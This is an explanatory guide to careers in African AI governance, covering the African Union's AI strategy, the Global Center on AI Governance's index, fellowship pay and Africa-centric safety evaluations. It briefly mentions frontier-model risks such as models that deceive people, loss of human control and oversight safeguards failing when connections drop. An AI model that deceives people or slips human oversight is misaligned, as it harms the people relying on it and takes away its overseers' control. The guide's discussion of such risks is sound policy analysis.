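# Careers in pan-African AI governance and the place of frontier AI safety in them

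## What the African Union's AI strategy asks for, and who carries it out

Pan-African AI governance is the work of making policies, rules and common negotiating positions on artificial intelligence for the African continent as a whole. The African Union, the Global Center on AI Governance (a research organisation concerned with AI and human rights) and several smaller research groups employ people to do this work. Much of it concerns development, data, jobs and rights. Some of it concerns frontier AI safety, which aims to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. People in the field disagree about how much attention frontier AI safety deserves in Africa, and the African Union's policy is compatible with both views.

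The African Union has 55 member states and its headquarters are in Addis Ababa. Heads of state meet in its Assembly and ministers in its Executive Council. The African Union Commission, a permanent secretariat, prepares their decisions and follows them up. Fifteen states at a time sit on the Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts and threats to the continent. AUDA-NEPAD, the Union's development agency, works from Midrand, near Johannesburg, and helps governments carry out development programmes.

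### The strategy and its safety provisions

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. It runs from 2025 to 2030 and has five focus areas: using AI for African development, reducing its risks, building what AI depends on (electricity, broadband, computing power, data, skills), cooperating within Africa and abroad, and raising investment. The strategy details these in fifteen action areas, most of which concern adoption and capacity in farming, health, schools, public services and startups. The tenth covers ethical principles and human rights, and the eleventh technical standards for safety and security.

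The strategy sets aside 2025 and 2026 for groundwork: governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training and the choice of centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. Most of the safety provisions should therefore have at least begun by now.

The strategy first treats AI safety much like ordinary cybersecurity. AI systems are safe when unauthorised people cannot get into them, data do not leak, and operators find and contain breaches quickly. Citing a British government paper on frontier AI, the strategy then adds threats from generative AI: cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images online; synthetic media that weaken trust in elections and government; and failures in critical infrastructure or military systems that come to rely on generative models. It also describes a military spiral in which an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict,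 one state raises its guard in response, and its rival does the same.

The strategy's pages on risk cover misuse and malfunction, but not loss of human control over a model. The closest it comes is a later recommendation that the African Union Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". A frontier safety specialist looking for a mandate inside the Union would have to start from that recommendation.

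Five of the strategy's requests directly concern safety. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), adopted at a ministerial meeting on AI on 16 April 2026, is a useful check on them.

- Technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems across the continent. Their status is unclear. The Council did not mention standards in April 2026 and called instead for adaptable regulatory frameworks or a charter.
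- Rules from member states for "advanced and complex AI Systems". Governments have mostly written strategies first. The African Union counted six stand-alone national AI strategies in July 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted fifteen national strategies or policies by September 2025, on a somewhat broader definition. A strategy is still some way from a rule. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) relays a finding that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.
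- An annual conference on AI safety and security, with the Commission as host. The Council named two earlier AI gatherings in its communiqué, a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in May 2025 and a startup conference in Algiers in December 2024. It named no safety conference. That suggests the series had not started, though the Council had no duty to list every event.
- An expert group on AI, peace and security. This one exists. The Council had called for a study of the subject in June 2024, a month before ministers adopted the strategy, and a nine-member advisory group came out of that decision, as TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* recounts. By April 2026 the group's policy brief had made progress. The full study and a Common African Position on AI were unfinished, and the Council told the Commission to speed them up.
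- A centre of excellence on AI safety and security. In April 2026 the Council directed the Commission only to "explore" a centre, and one for AI in general: research, policy coordination, training, and the use of AI in peace and security work.

Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, had already found the operational detail behind the strategy's security provisions underdeveloped, and later events mostly support that finding. The expert group is the exception, probably because it never depended on the strategy. A standing body wanted the group's work done and could supply a secretariat.

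Organisations outside the African Union have filled part of the gap. In November 2025 the Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with Canadian and British backing (AI4D, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, 2025). The hub covers nearly the same subject as the centre the strategy proposed, but it is a university lab with no authority over governments. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) suggested a temporary expert working group on safety as a quicker option. They addressed the proposal to the Africa AI Council rather than the African Union. The council belongs to Smart Africa, a separate alliance of governments and companies. Others want a full African AI safety institute.

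### What the Union did in 2026

The April communiqué is mainly about sovereignty. The Council wants Africa to control its own AI "in the entire AI ecosystem", asks for an African Fund for AI to pay for infrastructure and startups, and supports keeping data on the continent. It also wants disclosure of source code for the stated purpose of helping African industry catch up, though safety researchers might welcome it too. On risk, the ministers listed cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and the use of AI as a weapon, and they endorsed "meaningful human control" as a principle for regulation.

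Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the meeting as the start of a move away from the Council's early enthusiasm for AI. Writing for Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council closely, they still found that the meeting gave too little attention to four subjects: autonomous weapons and drones, the water and energy that data centres use, job losses from automation, and human rights, especially biometric surveillance. They do not list the testing of frontier models, so even these friendly critics of the Union's security policy are asking for something other than frontier safety as its specialists understand it.

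On 17 February 2026 the Commission also signed a memorandum of understanding with Google, which builds frontier models. The African Union's (2026) announcement lists five priorities: AI and cloud infrastructure; skills; research and centres of excellence; startups; and policy, governance and responsible AI frameworks. Google announced a training programme for public officials and free access to Gemini Pro, one of its AI products, and said it aims to train three million students and teachers by 2030. Safety testing could fit under the fifth priority, but neither side announced any. This looks like a missed opportunity for someone advising the Commission, because a government body has more leverage over a developer while negotiating a partnership than afterwards.

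### Why governments need not follow it

The Continental AI Strategy is a policy framework that the African Union cannot enforce. It gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domesticating it, which in Union usage means turning a continental text into national policy or law. A government that does nothing breaks no obligation, and when the Council took up the strategy in April 2026, it could only request that members move faster. The Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection, by contrast, is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. Dersso and Habu want the Council to consider using those ratifications to strengthen AI governance.

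Turobov's *Strategic paradox* (2025), a study for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, covers 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Turobov found that, apart from the strategy and a handful of directives, most were broad digital policies or communiqués, with non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and weak coordination. Some 590 million Africans lack electricity, and on his reading the Union treats this lack of capacity as the reason to act, deliberately writing ambitious policy to attract the money and institutions needed to carry it out. He sees a danger that no body will be able to fund or enforce the resulting plans.

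The Union can be slow to agree on texts. According to his survey, it proposed a pan-African charter on ethical AI in 2018 and a working group to study a common African stance in 2019. In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council was still calling for frameworks or a charter and waiting for a common position.

Non-binding instruments still have some influence. In Kigali in April 2025, forty-nine African countries endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, affirms the vision in the Union's strategy. The number of national strategies has also grown since 2024, but it is hard to say how much of that growth the Union caused, since several governments had started drafting theirs before July 2024.

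### Who holds the file, and how people get in

Within the Commission, the Information Society Division, part of the Department of Infrastructure and Energy, is responsible for the strategy. The team is small. The Union's 2023 advertisement for a head of the division, reprinted in Great Rwanda Jobs' *Head of Division Information Society* (2023), listed six direct reports and a grade of P5, a senior professional rank. Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, coordinated the technical team that wrote the strategy. UNESCO gave technical support, and outside experts contributed, including Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance.

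Other parts of the Union besides the division also work on AI. The advisory group reports on the peace and security side of the Commission. AUDA-NEPAD published its own AI plan, the *Roadmap* (2025), drawing on a ten-member expert panel that dates from 2016. In February 2026 the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the Union's champion for AI. Dersso and Habu warn that so many initiatives could leave the Union with several AI policies at once. An applicant should find out which of these bodies a job would serve, because a good paper written for one may never reach the others.

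Permanent AI jobs are rare. The African Union Commission's *Note Verbale* (2025), a diplomatic note that circulated vacancies to member states in July 2025, has 24 entries, from director of the statistics institute to warehouse assistant in Addis Ababa, and none is about AI. The closest match among recent notices is AUDA-NEPAD's *Re-advertisement Vacancy Announcement* for a senior adviser on science, technology and innovation, whose duties include helping Africa take part in the AI revolution. The agency had already advertised that post at least once.

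The nearest guide to pay is a digital post in a field related to AI. AUDA-NEPAD's *Programme Officer Infrastructure and Digitalisation*, a mid-level job in Johannesburg that closed to applicants in July 2026, offered a basic salary of $35,044.83, a post adjustment of 57% and a housing allowance of $21,832.88, or roughly $77,000 a year before a gratuity of 15%. Only citizens of member states could apply. At the Commission, JobNow's *Fresh Jobs at The African Union (AU)* lists a finance officer at grade P2, a junior professional rank, with total annual pay of $85,212 for international recruits and $66,752 for local ones, so a candidate who already lives in Addis Ababa can earn about a fifth less for the same work.

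Nationality also counts in selection. In a ruling published by AfricanLII, an online law library, the Union's administrative tribunal puts competence, efficiency and integrity first, followed by fair geographical representation, gender parity and the claims of serving staff. The African Union's *Decision on the New AU-Wide Quota System* adds a formula for professional posts, based half on membership, which counts equally for every state, and half on the scale that sets states' budget contributions. If nobody applies from the least represented countries, the Commission is to ask their governments to propose candidates. An applicant from a country that already fills its quota is therefore at a disadvantage, however much they know about AI.

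The application window can be short. The African Union's *Program Officer* (2026), a skills post that the Commission advertised in September 2026, stayed open for two weeks and required the Union's own CV template, so it helps to have a CV ready in that format. According to Jobzilla's *Committee Clerk (PAP) at African Union*, regular contracts run for three years, with the first year on probation, and then renew for two years at a time. The African Union's *Ombuds Report 2025* (2025) has sections on staff complaints about unclear recruitment and the lack of career development.

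Many outsiders will find the other routes more realistic. The Information Society Division commissions studies from outside. Its tender for an audit of digital markets across the continent, the African Union's *Consultancy Services to Conduct a Regulatory Audit* (2025), was addressed to firms, so an individual would normally need to join a bidder's team. Donors also pay for advisers. *Senior Technical Advisor*, a notice from the German development agency GIZ, advertises for a soil health adviser whom GIZ would second to AUDA-NEPAD. The same arrangement would also allow a donor to second an AI safety adviser. Younger candidates can apply for the Union's Digital and Innovation Fellowship for 2026/2027, which also receives German funding. It is a placement to build digital tools with Union staff, according to enpact's *CDCP Digital Communications Fellow* (2026).

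Members of expert groups are appointed, and they seem to need a reputation built elsewhere. Samson Itodo, who chairs the advisory group, was head of Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civil society organisation, when he joined. Members serve four years and the group reports every six months, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*.

### What an adviser can and cannot do

An adviser inside the Union can shape the texts it drafts. The teams are small enough that one informed person may decide whether a draft mentions frontier models at all, and governments with little expertise of their own may then borrow the wording. An adviser can also bring subjects to ministers' attention and prepare common positions before global meetings such as the G20, where the Union has a seat.

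Advisers in Addis Ababa have little money, enforcement power or access to AI models. They cannot make a member state pass a law on advanced AI or make a developer hand over a model for testing. Progress also depends on other people's schedules, as the unfinished common position shows.

The most concrete opening for frontier safety is modest. In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission and the advisory group to monitor developments in AI and send it periodic reports on emerging risks, with recommendations on regulation. The Council let the people writing the reports decide which risks to include.

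## Working on rights and development: the Global Center on AI Governance and its index

The Global Center on AI Governance is a South African think tank whose stated mission is to reduce the global inequalities that AI makes worse. It takes a human-rights-based approach, which means basing AI governance on the rights of the people AI affects, starting with those most exposed to harm. It is a natural place to apply for people who want to work on African AI policy outside the African Union, but it has few staff posts. Far more people work for it on short contracts, mostly as researchers for its Global Index on Responsible AI, which measures how well each country's government protects rights when governing AI.

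### The Center as an employer

According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), a team of 13 produced more than 45 publications in 2025/26 and spoke at more than 70 events. That is over three publications and five talks per person, so staff can expect to write quickly and speak in public often. The team includes a head of research, several researchers, a community manager and a communications officer.

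The Center does much of its research through the African Observatory on Responsible AI, one of its main projects. In 2025 the Observatory's staff added questions about AI to a national survey of South African attitudes. From 3,095 interviews, they found that around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. They hope to repeat the study in other African countries. Hardly anyone else collects this sort of evidence, which is useful to a government deciding how to consult the public on AI.

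The Center's staff also teach certificate courses run with the universities of Cape Town, Pretoria and the Witwatersrand, and a free online course that was planned for 200 people and admitted more than 1,000. The Center provides the secretariat for a network of officials from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. It has also begun to work on AI safety through the African hub it runs with the University of Cape Town, where it concentrates on harms to marginalised groups, particularly women and girls.

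The rest is commissioned research. For the Gates Foundation, the Center led a network of experts who supported 50 projects using generative AI in poorer countries and reported on whether the tools were useful and safe there. Luminate, a philanthropic funder, paid for a study of technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Google and Meta have also commissioned work.

### Rachel Adams and the leadership

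Rachel Adams, the Center's founder, came to AI through human rights. She holds degrees in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Rachel Adams*. The Org's directory entry, *Rachel Adams*, lists earlier posts at the South African Human Rights Commission and the Human Sciences Research Council, a public research body. She then led large grant-funded projects on AI and was a lead drafter of the African Union's strategy. Her route suggests that a legal or policy background is enough to reach the top of this part of the field, though it would prepare someone less well for testing AI models.

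In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Adams argues that AI is widening the gap between rich and poor countries along colonial lines. Wealthy countries and a handful of companies take most of the gains, while poorer countries supply minerals, data and cheap labour, such as the workers who label training data and moderate content, and have little say over the technology. If this is right, an AI system can do harm while working exactly as its developer intended, and making models more reliable will not solve the problem. The argument is still compatible with work on frontier safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites the book to support the view that frontier models pose risks everywhere but will not affect everyone equally.

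Adams now has two jobs. In January 2026 she became research professor and executive director at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, Cambridge's announcement of the appointment, describes her as the Global Center's founder and CEO, and she was still speaking as CEO in July 2026. The Global Center's executive director, Fola Adeleke, has also been an assistant professor at Saint Mary's University's business school since August 2025. Because both leaders divide their time, an applicant has good reason to ask who would supervise the job day to day.

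### How researchers build the index

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) is the first edition of the index. It covers 138 countries, 41 of them African, and 19 subject areas, including gender equality, public procurement, labour protection, and the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI systems. Its evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023.

The work starts with regional hubs, partner organisations that each manage a group of countries. In the first edition, a hub recruited and trained 12 national researchers, supervised them, helped review their results and wrote the regional analysis, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* by IDFI, a Georgian institute that served as a hub. The partners included universities and research groups in Ghana, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, so an African applicant could also look for work at one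 of those.

Each country researcher in the first edition then answered 98 questions on every subject area, or 1,862 in all, and supplied evidence under three headings that the Center calls pillars:

- Government frameworks: national laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines.
- Government actions: steps to develop or carry out a framework, and official initiatives where no framework exists.
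- Non-state actors: relevant work by universities, civil society organisations and companies.

On gender equality, for instance, a researcher in Kenya could record a Strathmore University study of gender bias in AI assistants even if the government had done nothing on the subject. The work is mostly desk research, with some interviews with officials, and requires patience with government websites and fluency in a local official language.

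A team of assessors reviewed the submissions before scoring. For each pillar, the Center scored every subject area from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores. It then adjusted the averages using World Bank and Freedom House data on factors such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression, and combined the three pillars into a weighted total. Two countries with identical AI policies can therefore receive different scores if one has weaker institutions. Africa's low ranking partly reflects this institutional weakness, which an AI ministry can do little to change.

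The 26.8% safety result mentioned earlier comes from this edition and represents 11 of 41 African countries. It is good evidence that governments had paid safety little attention by late 2023. It does not directly measure attention to frontier AI, because a rule on the accuracy of a hospital's diagnostic software would fall under the same heading as a rule on advanced general-purpose models.

### The second edition

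The Center released the second edition of its index in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. This edition covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, from November 2023 to September 2025. One local expert in each country collected the evidence.

The index's method has changed a good deal. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's summary of the results, lists the new pillars as AI policy (both rules and their implementation), civil society engagement, and enabling conditions. Five broader groups have replaced the old dimensions: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. Researchers now have to look separately for signs that a government is carrying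 out its policies, such as budgets, oversight bodies and monitoring systems.

Africa's average score was 22 out of 100, the lowest of any region and 13 points below the world average. Six countries beat the world average: Nigeria (45.93), Egypt (41.26), Kenya (39.53), Ghana (38.43), Benin (37.01) and Morocco. Researchers documented 170 cases across the continent in which a framework covered one of the index's topics, but only 21% were legally enforceable. African governments had acted on 65.52% of their frameworks on labour and skills, but on 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. Much of this difference may be because training programmes are popular and relatively easy to start, whereas ethical rules can restrict what the government itself does.

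It is hard to say whether African governments have done more on safety since 2023. The Center's summary gives no African figure to compare with the 26.8%, and the new categories would make a direct comparison doubtful anyway. Worldwide, the Center found AI safety and security to be one of the fastest-growing areas of governance, but it had reservations because much of the activity concerned technical safeguards. Only 49 of the 135 countries had frameworks on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier, and researchers found credible evidence of governments misusing AI in 35 countries.

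This criticism shows that the Center is most concerned with deployment risk, which comes from how an AI system is used in a given place, for example when a government uses it for surveillance. Frontier safety specialists tend to start from model risk, which comes from what a model can do, such as deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Someone who mainly wants to study model risk would probably find the index frustrating to work on.

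### What the index cannot show

Adams and colleagues acknowledged that the first edition did not measure whether AI systems met responsible standards in practice, how technology companies behaved, or how good a country's policies were. The second edition is better on policy quality because it covers implementation. Even so, a budget or a public consultation is evidence only that a government has acted, and the people affected may be no safer as a result.

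Researchers documented cases of unacceptable-risk AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, even though Kenya and Ghana are among Africa's four highest scorers. A country can have relatively good policies and harmful systems at the same time. Researchers may also find more abuses in countries where journalists and civil society are active, in which case an absence of reported cases elsewhere would be poor evidence of safety.

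Changes in rank should be interpreted with similar care. 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* reports that Nigeria rose 42 places to 38th, and that its government took the result as a sign of the country's leadership. Nigeria had started from a low base. Dataphyte's *Nigeria trails Benin, Senegal in Responsible AI* recorded a score of 6.97 out of 100 for government actions in the first edition. Nigeria has since produced a national AI strategy, so some of the improvement is surely real. But the Center changed the index's pillars between the two editions, which may account for part of the rise.

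The index is most useful for finding missing laws and holding governments to their commitments. A ministry deciding whether a particular model is safe to use in a hospital or power grid would need a safety evaluation, which tests whether the model can cause, or tends to cause, a specified harm.

### What a country researcher earns

The Center published its call for country researchers on 1 July 2025. Ogar (2025) reproduced the terms a week later in *Join the Global Index on Responsible AI as a Country Researcher*. The pay was $1,000 to $3,000 "per country researcher", depending on the amount of evidence and the local cost of living, for 60 to 80 hours of data collection and analysis between October and December. There was also a training session in September. A later jobs-board listing, *Country Researcher*, gave the same figures as a monthly salary.

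The difference is large. On the monthly reading, a researcher would earn $3,000 to $9,000 over the three months.

| How to read the offer | Lowest hourly rate | Highest hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total fee, 60–80 hours | $12.50 | $50 |
| Total fee, with 20 hours of training on top | $10 | $37.50 |
| Monthly fee for three months, 60–80 hours | $37.50 | $150 |

The payment is almost certainly a total fee, since the call ties it to the researcher and doesn't mention months. It is less clear whether the hours include training. Adeleke estimated about 20 hours of training and 40 to 60 hours of work in *Invitation to Collaborate*, a separate message to research organisations in Europe and North America, which adds up to the same 60 to 80 hours. Paid researchers' training may therefore have been counted in the total, but a future applicant should ask. The organisations Adeleke wrote to received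 no money, because the Center had reserved its budget for poorer and underrepresented regions.

Competition is stiff for a contract of this size. More than 1,000 people applied to join the network as researchers, coordinators or reviewers, and the Center took on just over 150, or roughly one in seven. The jobs board listed the role as entry-level, but the Center asked for in-depth knowledge of AI governance and advanced research skills. The pay is too low to live on, but for a lawyer or academic who already follows their country's AI policy, it is reasonable side income and the work is a good way to meet people in the field.

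Fellowships in the same area can pay less for more time. Code for Africa's *AI Ethics Fellowship*, which closed to applicants in March 2026, offered two mid-career professionals from the Sahel and neighbouring countries $500 a month for three months. Fellows were to receive mentoring and training while writing workplace AI policies, impact assessments and regulatory reports. The call set no weekly hours, but at 20 hours a week the stipend would come to less than $6 an hour. A fellow would have to value the contacts and published work highly to make up for the low pay.

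### Project money, job security and independence

The Center's most important funders are Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). Through a joint programme, AI4D, they fund the Center's three major projects: the observatory, the index and the safety hub. If either government cut its aid budget, all three could suffer at once. In 2025 the US government closed its aid agency, USAID, which had helped to fund the first edition of the index.

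Project funding also makes the work irregular. The Center planned to publish the index every year, but two years passed between the first and second editions, so a country researcher cannot count on a contract each autumn. The support jobs are also short. The Global Center on AI Governance's *We are Hiring! Survey Solutions Admin* (2025) offered about four hours' work a day from August to November. Between March 2024 and March 2026, the Center's news page listed only one staff vacancy, for a community manager.

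Projects can also move between organisations. The index began in December 2022 at Research ICT Africa, another South African think tank, with Canadian funding, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI*. By the time the first edition came out, the Center was running it and Research ICT Africa was a partner. The two organisations do similar policy research and have both relied on IDRC, so an employee who moved from one to the other would still be at risk from a Canadian funding cut. Anyone considering a job at either may want to ask which grant pays for it and when that grant ends.

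Some of the governments whose countries the index ranks also fund it, which raises a mild question about its independence. There is little sign of favouritism. Britain came seventh in 2026, but Canada scored 55.17, far behind Norway's 74.66. The Center's policy is to publish the underlying data so that others can check the scores.

The money from companies is more awkward. Google commissioned a training toolkit for Africa's data protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google. It also paid for model frameworks for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under official supervision. Meta's regional public policy team commissioned a report on harmonizing AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. The director in charge of Meta's privacy advocacy in that region sits on the Center's international advisory board. The Center lists both companies as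 partners but not as funders. Its board of directors offers limited outside scrutiny, since two of the three members are Adams and Adeleke.

None of this proves that a sponsor has changed a finding, and the Center would have less to spend on training regulators if it refused such work. But Google and Meta both develop frontier models, so a researcher who expects to criticise them should find out before signing whether a sponsor can see, delay or veto a publication.

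## Working on frontier safety from Africa: training routes and research methods

People in Africa often enter frontier safety research through a fellowship, which pays them to work on one supervised project for a few months. The ILINA Program runs one for African graduates, mostly online. AI Safety South Africa, a small organisation in Cape Town, ran another in early 2026 that was open to applicants from anywhere. The University of Cape Town also plans to offer students places through the safety hub it runs with the Global Center on AI Governance.

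### ILINA's fellowship and its pay

ILINA recruits talented Africans to work on global catastrophic risks, mainly those from AI. Its Junior Research Fellowship has a governance track for people with a social science or humanities background and a technical track for people with quantitative skills who can program in Python. People with a legal background can also do this work; ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*.

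The 2026 notice, *Junior Research Fellowship*, offered $5,000 for weekly seminars from April to June and a research project from August to November. The project required at least 20 hours a week, or about 350 hours in total, so the pay was at most about $14 an hour, and less if seminar hours are included. That is near the bottom of the $12.50 to $50 an hour that the index's country researchers could earn.

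Two years earlier, the ILINA Program (2024) offered $3,500 for a project lasting from early September to late November, or about 250 hours at the same weekly minimum. The hourly rate has therefore barely changed, and the extra $1,500 pays for a longer project.

ILINA wants to raise its stipends to match other fellowships on AI risk, and requested $12,000 per fellow on Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money. A grant-maker on the site approved the request, so future applicants may want to ask whether the stipend has gone up. GovAI, a research centre in London, runs one of these other fellowships. Its applied track offers £12,000 for three months of full-time work, plus travel support and weekday lunches (Ogar, *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*, 2026). The research track pays the same, according to AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*.

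Former ILINA fellows have gone on to GovAI's research fellowship and other programmes, though ILINA did not say how many. GovAI's alumni work for governments, think tanks, universities and frontier developers, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. ILINA may therefore be most valuable as a first step towards better-paid work, though much of that work is outside Africa.

The research topics have become more practical. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included the question of how to make governments in poorer countries more concerned about existential risk. A year later, in *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, the program invited projects on advising African policymakers, adapting European AI law to countries with less capacity, and legal protection for whistleblowers. A fellow on the whistleblowing project might ask what counts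 as a "reasonable belief" in a danger when experts disagree about it. A lawyer could use this kind of work in many other jobs.

Much of ILINA's money appears to come from one donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises philanthropists concerned with humanity's long-term survival on which grants to make, lists $369,000 for ILINA in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 the outright grant fell to $121,000. Tallinn pledged up to $459,000 more in matching funds, which depend on what ILINA raises from others. Anyone considering a longer job there may want to ask how much of the match it has secured.

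### Cape Town: a fellowship and a university hub

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship brought ten people to Cape Town from January to April 2026. Its call for applicants, *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, offered $3,000 a month, private accommodation, workday meals and travel support. These terms were better than ILINA's, particularly for someone who would otherwise pay rent.

| Fellowship | Stipend | Approximate hours | Pay per hour |
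|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, 2024 | $3,500 | 250 | $14 |
| ILINA, 2026 | $5,000 | 350 | $14 |
| ILINA, as proposed to donors | $12,000 | 350 | $34 |
| Cooperative AI, Cape Town | $9,000, plus housing | 520 | $17 |
| GovAI, London | £12,000 | 480 | £25 |

The ILINA hours exclude seminars, and the last two rows assume a 40-hour week. ILINA fellows can also live at home and keep a part-time job, whereas GovAI fellows have to pay London living costs.

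Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together when their interests differ. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes several of the fellows' projects. Omer Abead, a fellow, developed a benchmark to test whether AI agents can judge when it is appropriate to share private information with one another. Two other fellows built a tool for exploring whether agents can faithfully represent people's views in a debate, and neither this subject nor Abead's is specific to Africa.

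The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan and six countries outside the continent, and about one applicant in 100 got a place. The fellowship is worth applying for, but an African graduate would also need another plan. The fellows finished only in April, and the foundation's account describes their projects but not the jobs they took next.

In its request on Manifund, AI Safety South Africa estimated the full cost of the Cape Town fellowship at about $20,500 per fellow, including 46% for stipends. The Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $30,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, so ILINA and the Cape Town fellowship partly depend on the same funder.

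AI Safety South Africa has received $117,000 for general support from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, and $134,000 for research into how evaluations work from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It has also run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Its director, Leo Hyams, reports helping at least ten people move into AI safety. They include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and a fellow at MATS, a research training programme. Both organisations are based outside Africa.

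The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security offers a more conventional academic route. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists planned places for 15 honours students (honours is a one-year postgraduate degree in South Africa), four master's students and one doctoral student. The hub also plans workshops on red-teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. By late August 2026 the UCT AI Initiative had closed applications for a master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping.

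The hub launched on 28 September 2025 with a three-year plan (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists modest targets: at least six publications, training for 20 researchers from seven countries, and influence on policy in two countries. These targets do not suggest much hiring, and the hub relies on the same British and Canadian aid as the Global Center's other main projects.

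Much of the hub's work will fall outside frontier safety. At the launch, the hub's co-leader, Jonathan Shock, called existential risks important but said researchers had paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and the labour market in African societies. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* promises tools for detecting risks in several African languages. Prospective students who want to work on frontier models should agree on a topic with a supervisor before they enrol.

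### Why a test may not carry over

However, Shock and several others at the hub helped write the most detailed account of how to study frontier risks under African conditions. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., February 2026) argues that developers and researchers design most safety evaluations for Western settings and may miss dangers that arise elsewhere.

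Every evaluation rests on assumptions about the language people use, who checks the model's output and what happens when something fails. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. An evaluator in London might assume that a doctor will read a model's advice before anyone acts on it, but sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against a World Health Organization threshold of 4.45. Only 40% of its health facilities have reliable electricity. Even if a model made mistakes no more often there than in London, it could do more damage because fewer people could catch them.

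The case for African evaluations is strongest where language, supervision or infrastructure affects the result. Whether a model can explain how to make a toxin depends little on where the user lives, although its refusals may be less reliable in some languages. Location matters much more in tests of human oversight, because a dropped connection can disable a safeguard that relies on someone watching an AI agent online.

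Ireri and colleagues propose a framework and support their case with reasoning and data on African infrastructure, but they report no test results. It is therefore unclear how often a model that passes tests elsewhere would fail in an African setting.

### What counts as a severe AI risk

The framework covers only severe AI risks and breaks each one into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger do harm) and an exposure (where the two meet). Ireri and colleagues illustrate this with the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s. The hazard was the same everywhere, but much of Africa had weak health services and large affected areas. The campaign used nearly the same approach there as elsewhere, and failed.

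The same breakdown works for AI. Suppose an armed group uses a model to write propaganda that turns one ethnic group against another. This use of the model is the hazard. Existing grievances and a lack of fact-checkers are vulnerabilities. The exposure includes people who have never used the internet, because the propaganda can reach them by radio or text message. An evaluator who tested only what the model wrote to its users would miss most of this.

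Two further conditions limit which cases count. The first is that the harm would not reach the threshold without frontier AI. This keeps attention on cases where changing the AI system would make the most difference, but it can give odd results. If an epidemic would have killed 3,000 people anyway, enough to cross the threshold, and bad advice from a model raised the toll to 6,000, the condition read literally would exclude the case despite the 3,000 extra deaths. Counting only the additional deaths would be more sensible.

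The harm must also be sudden. Ireri and colleagues set the main threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries over months, and also count hundreds within weeks. They based these numbers on recent African disasters, including the killing of hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in Axum, Ethiopia, in 2020. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would not qualify, so critics can fairly object that the threshold leaves out slow harms.

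### Measuring economic loss

Ireri and colleagues also count a country as meeting the threshold if its economic losses reach 5% of its GDP. They object to the fixed sums that frontier developers use. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the effect of a loss that size would vary greatly between countries.

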